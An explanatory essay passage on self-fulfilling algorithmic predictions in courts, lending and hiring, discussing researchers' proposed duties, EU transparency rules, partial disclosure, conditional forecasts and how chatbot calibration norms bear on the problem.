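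Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers and users must make sure a tool predicts only behaviour that would happen regardless of the prediction, and must be accountable for any harm when it doesn't. This requires what they call explainability-in-context, which means understanding how a tool affects the courts and prisons around it as well as how it calculates a score. Checking past predictions against outcomes isn't enough, because that doesn't show why they agree. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025), a paper for a European workshop on algorithmic fairness, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue that regulators and policymakers also have new responsibilities.

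In the story, the court's decision makes the prediction come true, and the young man's feelings about his score play no part. The duties could still apply to scores that people see. A lender would then have to know how borrowers react to reading their scores, and it can learn this only from tests like those above. Taken literally, though, the first duty would rule out any disclosed score that makes people behave as predicted, even one that benefits them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't want to abolish risk tools. A judge's private hunch can also be self-fulfilling, and it is much harder to examine.

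Perdomo is more relaxed about influence, calling it "a feature, not a bug", because people make predictions to improve things. Doctors, for example, predict illness so that they can treat it, which is closer to a self-defeating prediction. But some self-fulfilling predictions are welcome too. Few people would object if a pupil did better at school because a teacher expected it, or if a borrower who usually repaid little repaid more after a favourable prediction.

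It is harder to say whether the lender may announce an encouraging forecast because it encourages people. With a slope of 0.3, a forecast of 80 per cent leads a few more borrowers to repay, but it is still wrong, and the lender knows it. With a slope of 1, forecasts of 80 per cent and 20 per cent would both come true, so the lender can't defend choosing 80 per cent by saying that it only reported the facts. It has to argue that 80 per cent is the better outcome, which is easy here but would be much harder if a chatbot were predicting whether somebody will leave their partner.

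King and Mertens add that a forecast is no longer really a prediction when everybody knows it was chosen for its effect. The lender could then tell borrowers that it hopes they will repay and believes they can. That might work less well than a forecast, but it would mislead nobody.

### Whether to tell people their scores

One good reason to tell people how software has scored them is that they can't challenge a mistake they don't know about. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for the personal data a firm holds about them and have errors corrected. If a firm makes an important decision about them entirely by computer, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and contest the result. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. For such uses, it requires that people be told a system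 is helping to decide about them, and gives them a right to an explanation of the part the system played.

These rights protect people from hidden mistakes, but they also mean more people will see scores they may react to. Bauer and Gill say their results are not an argument against transparency, which they want firms to combine with other measures.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure can be partial. A firm could, for example, publish its error rates but show its code only to regulators. Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with firms that defend secrecy by saying people would otherwise cheat the system. They propose that a firm should normally have to disclose more if its system shows certain patterns of error, such as much lower accuracy for one social group than another.

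Self-fulfilling scores would weaken that safeguard. If people with wrong scores start to behave as predicted, the published error rates will look better than they should, perhaps most for the group the system treats worst. Regulators could avoid this by asking for error rates among people who had not seen their scores.

Firms could also change how they present a score. Bauer and Gill suggest explaining that it is only a probability, so that people don't treat it as a standard. This is honest and costs little, but they haven't tested it, and a vague forecast can still influence people. In Gorny and colleagues' experiment, people gave less after seeing a forecast that covered a wide range.

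Bauer and Gill also suggest that managers explain why they overruled a bad score. An employee who hears "your interview convinced me that the software was wrong" has little reason to think that the manager expects poor work. Such an explanation directly addresses moral wiggle room, but it would not help with an employee who has taken the low score as a standard.

Letting people challenge a score seems the fairest remedy, but it works only if they want to. Bauer and Gill note that someone might not challenge a wrong score because it gives them an excuse. Their experiment couldn't test this, since borrowers had no way to object. They prefer to let people check the data before the firm calculates a score, which would prevent some wrong scores from being disclosed. This wouldn't help when the data are correct but the model is wrong.

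A conditional forecast predicts what will happen under each choice a person could make. A university could tell a student that people with similar results usually pass if they do the weekly exercises and usually fail if they don't. The student can then decide whether to do the exercises, and neither choice makes the forecast wrong. But students who do the exercises may also be more motivated in other ways. Unless the university knows that the exercises themselves help, a student who does them because of the forecast may not improve.

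Chatbots could easily give forecasts of this kind, because they can ask users what they are considering. The rules that developers publish for their assistants cover some of the problem in general terms. In the constitution it published in January 2026, for example, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and not to manipulate people. Calibration would rule out a flattering forecast that is false, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell a user who is considering applying for a job and will probably do whatever it predicts.
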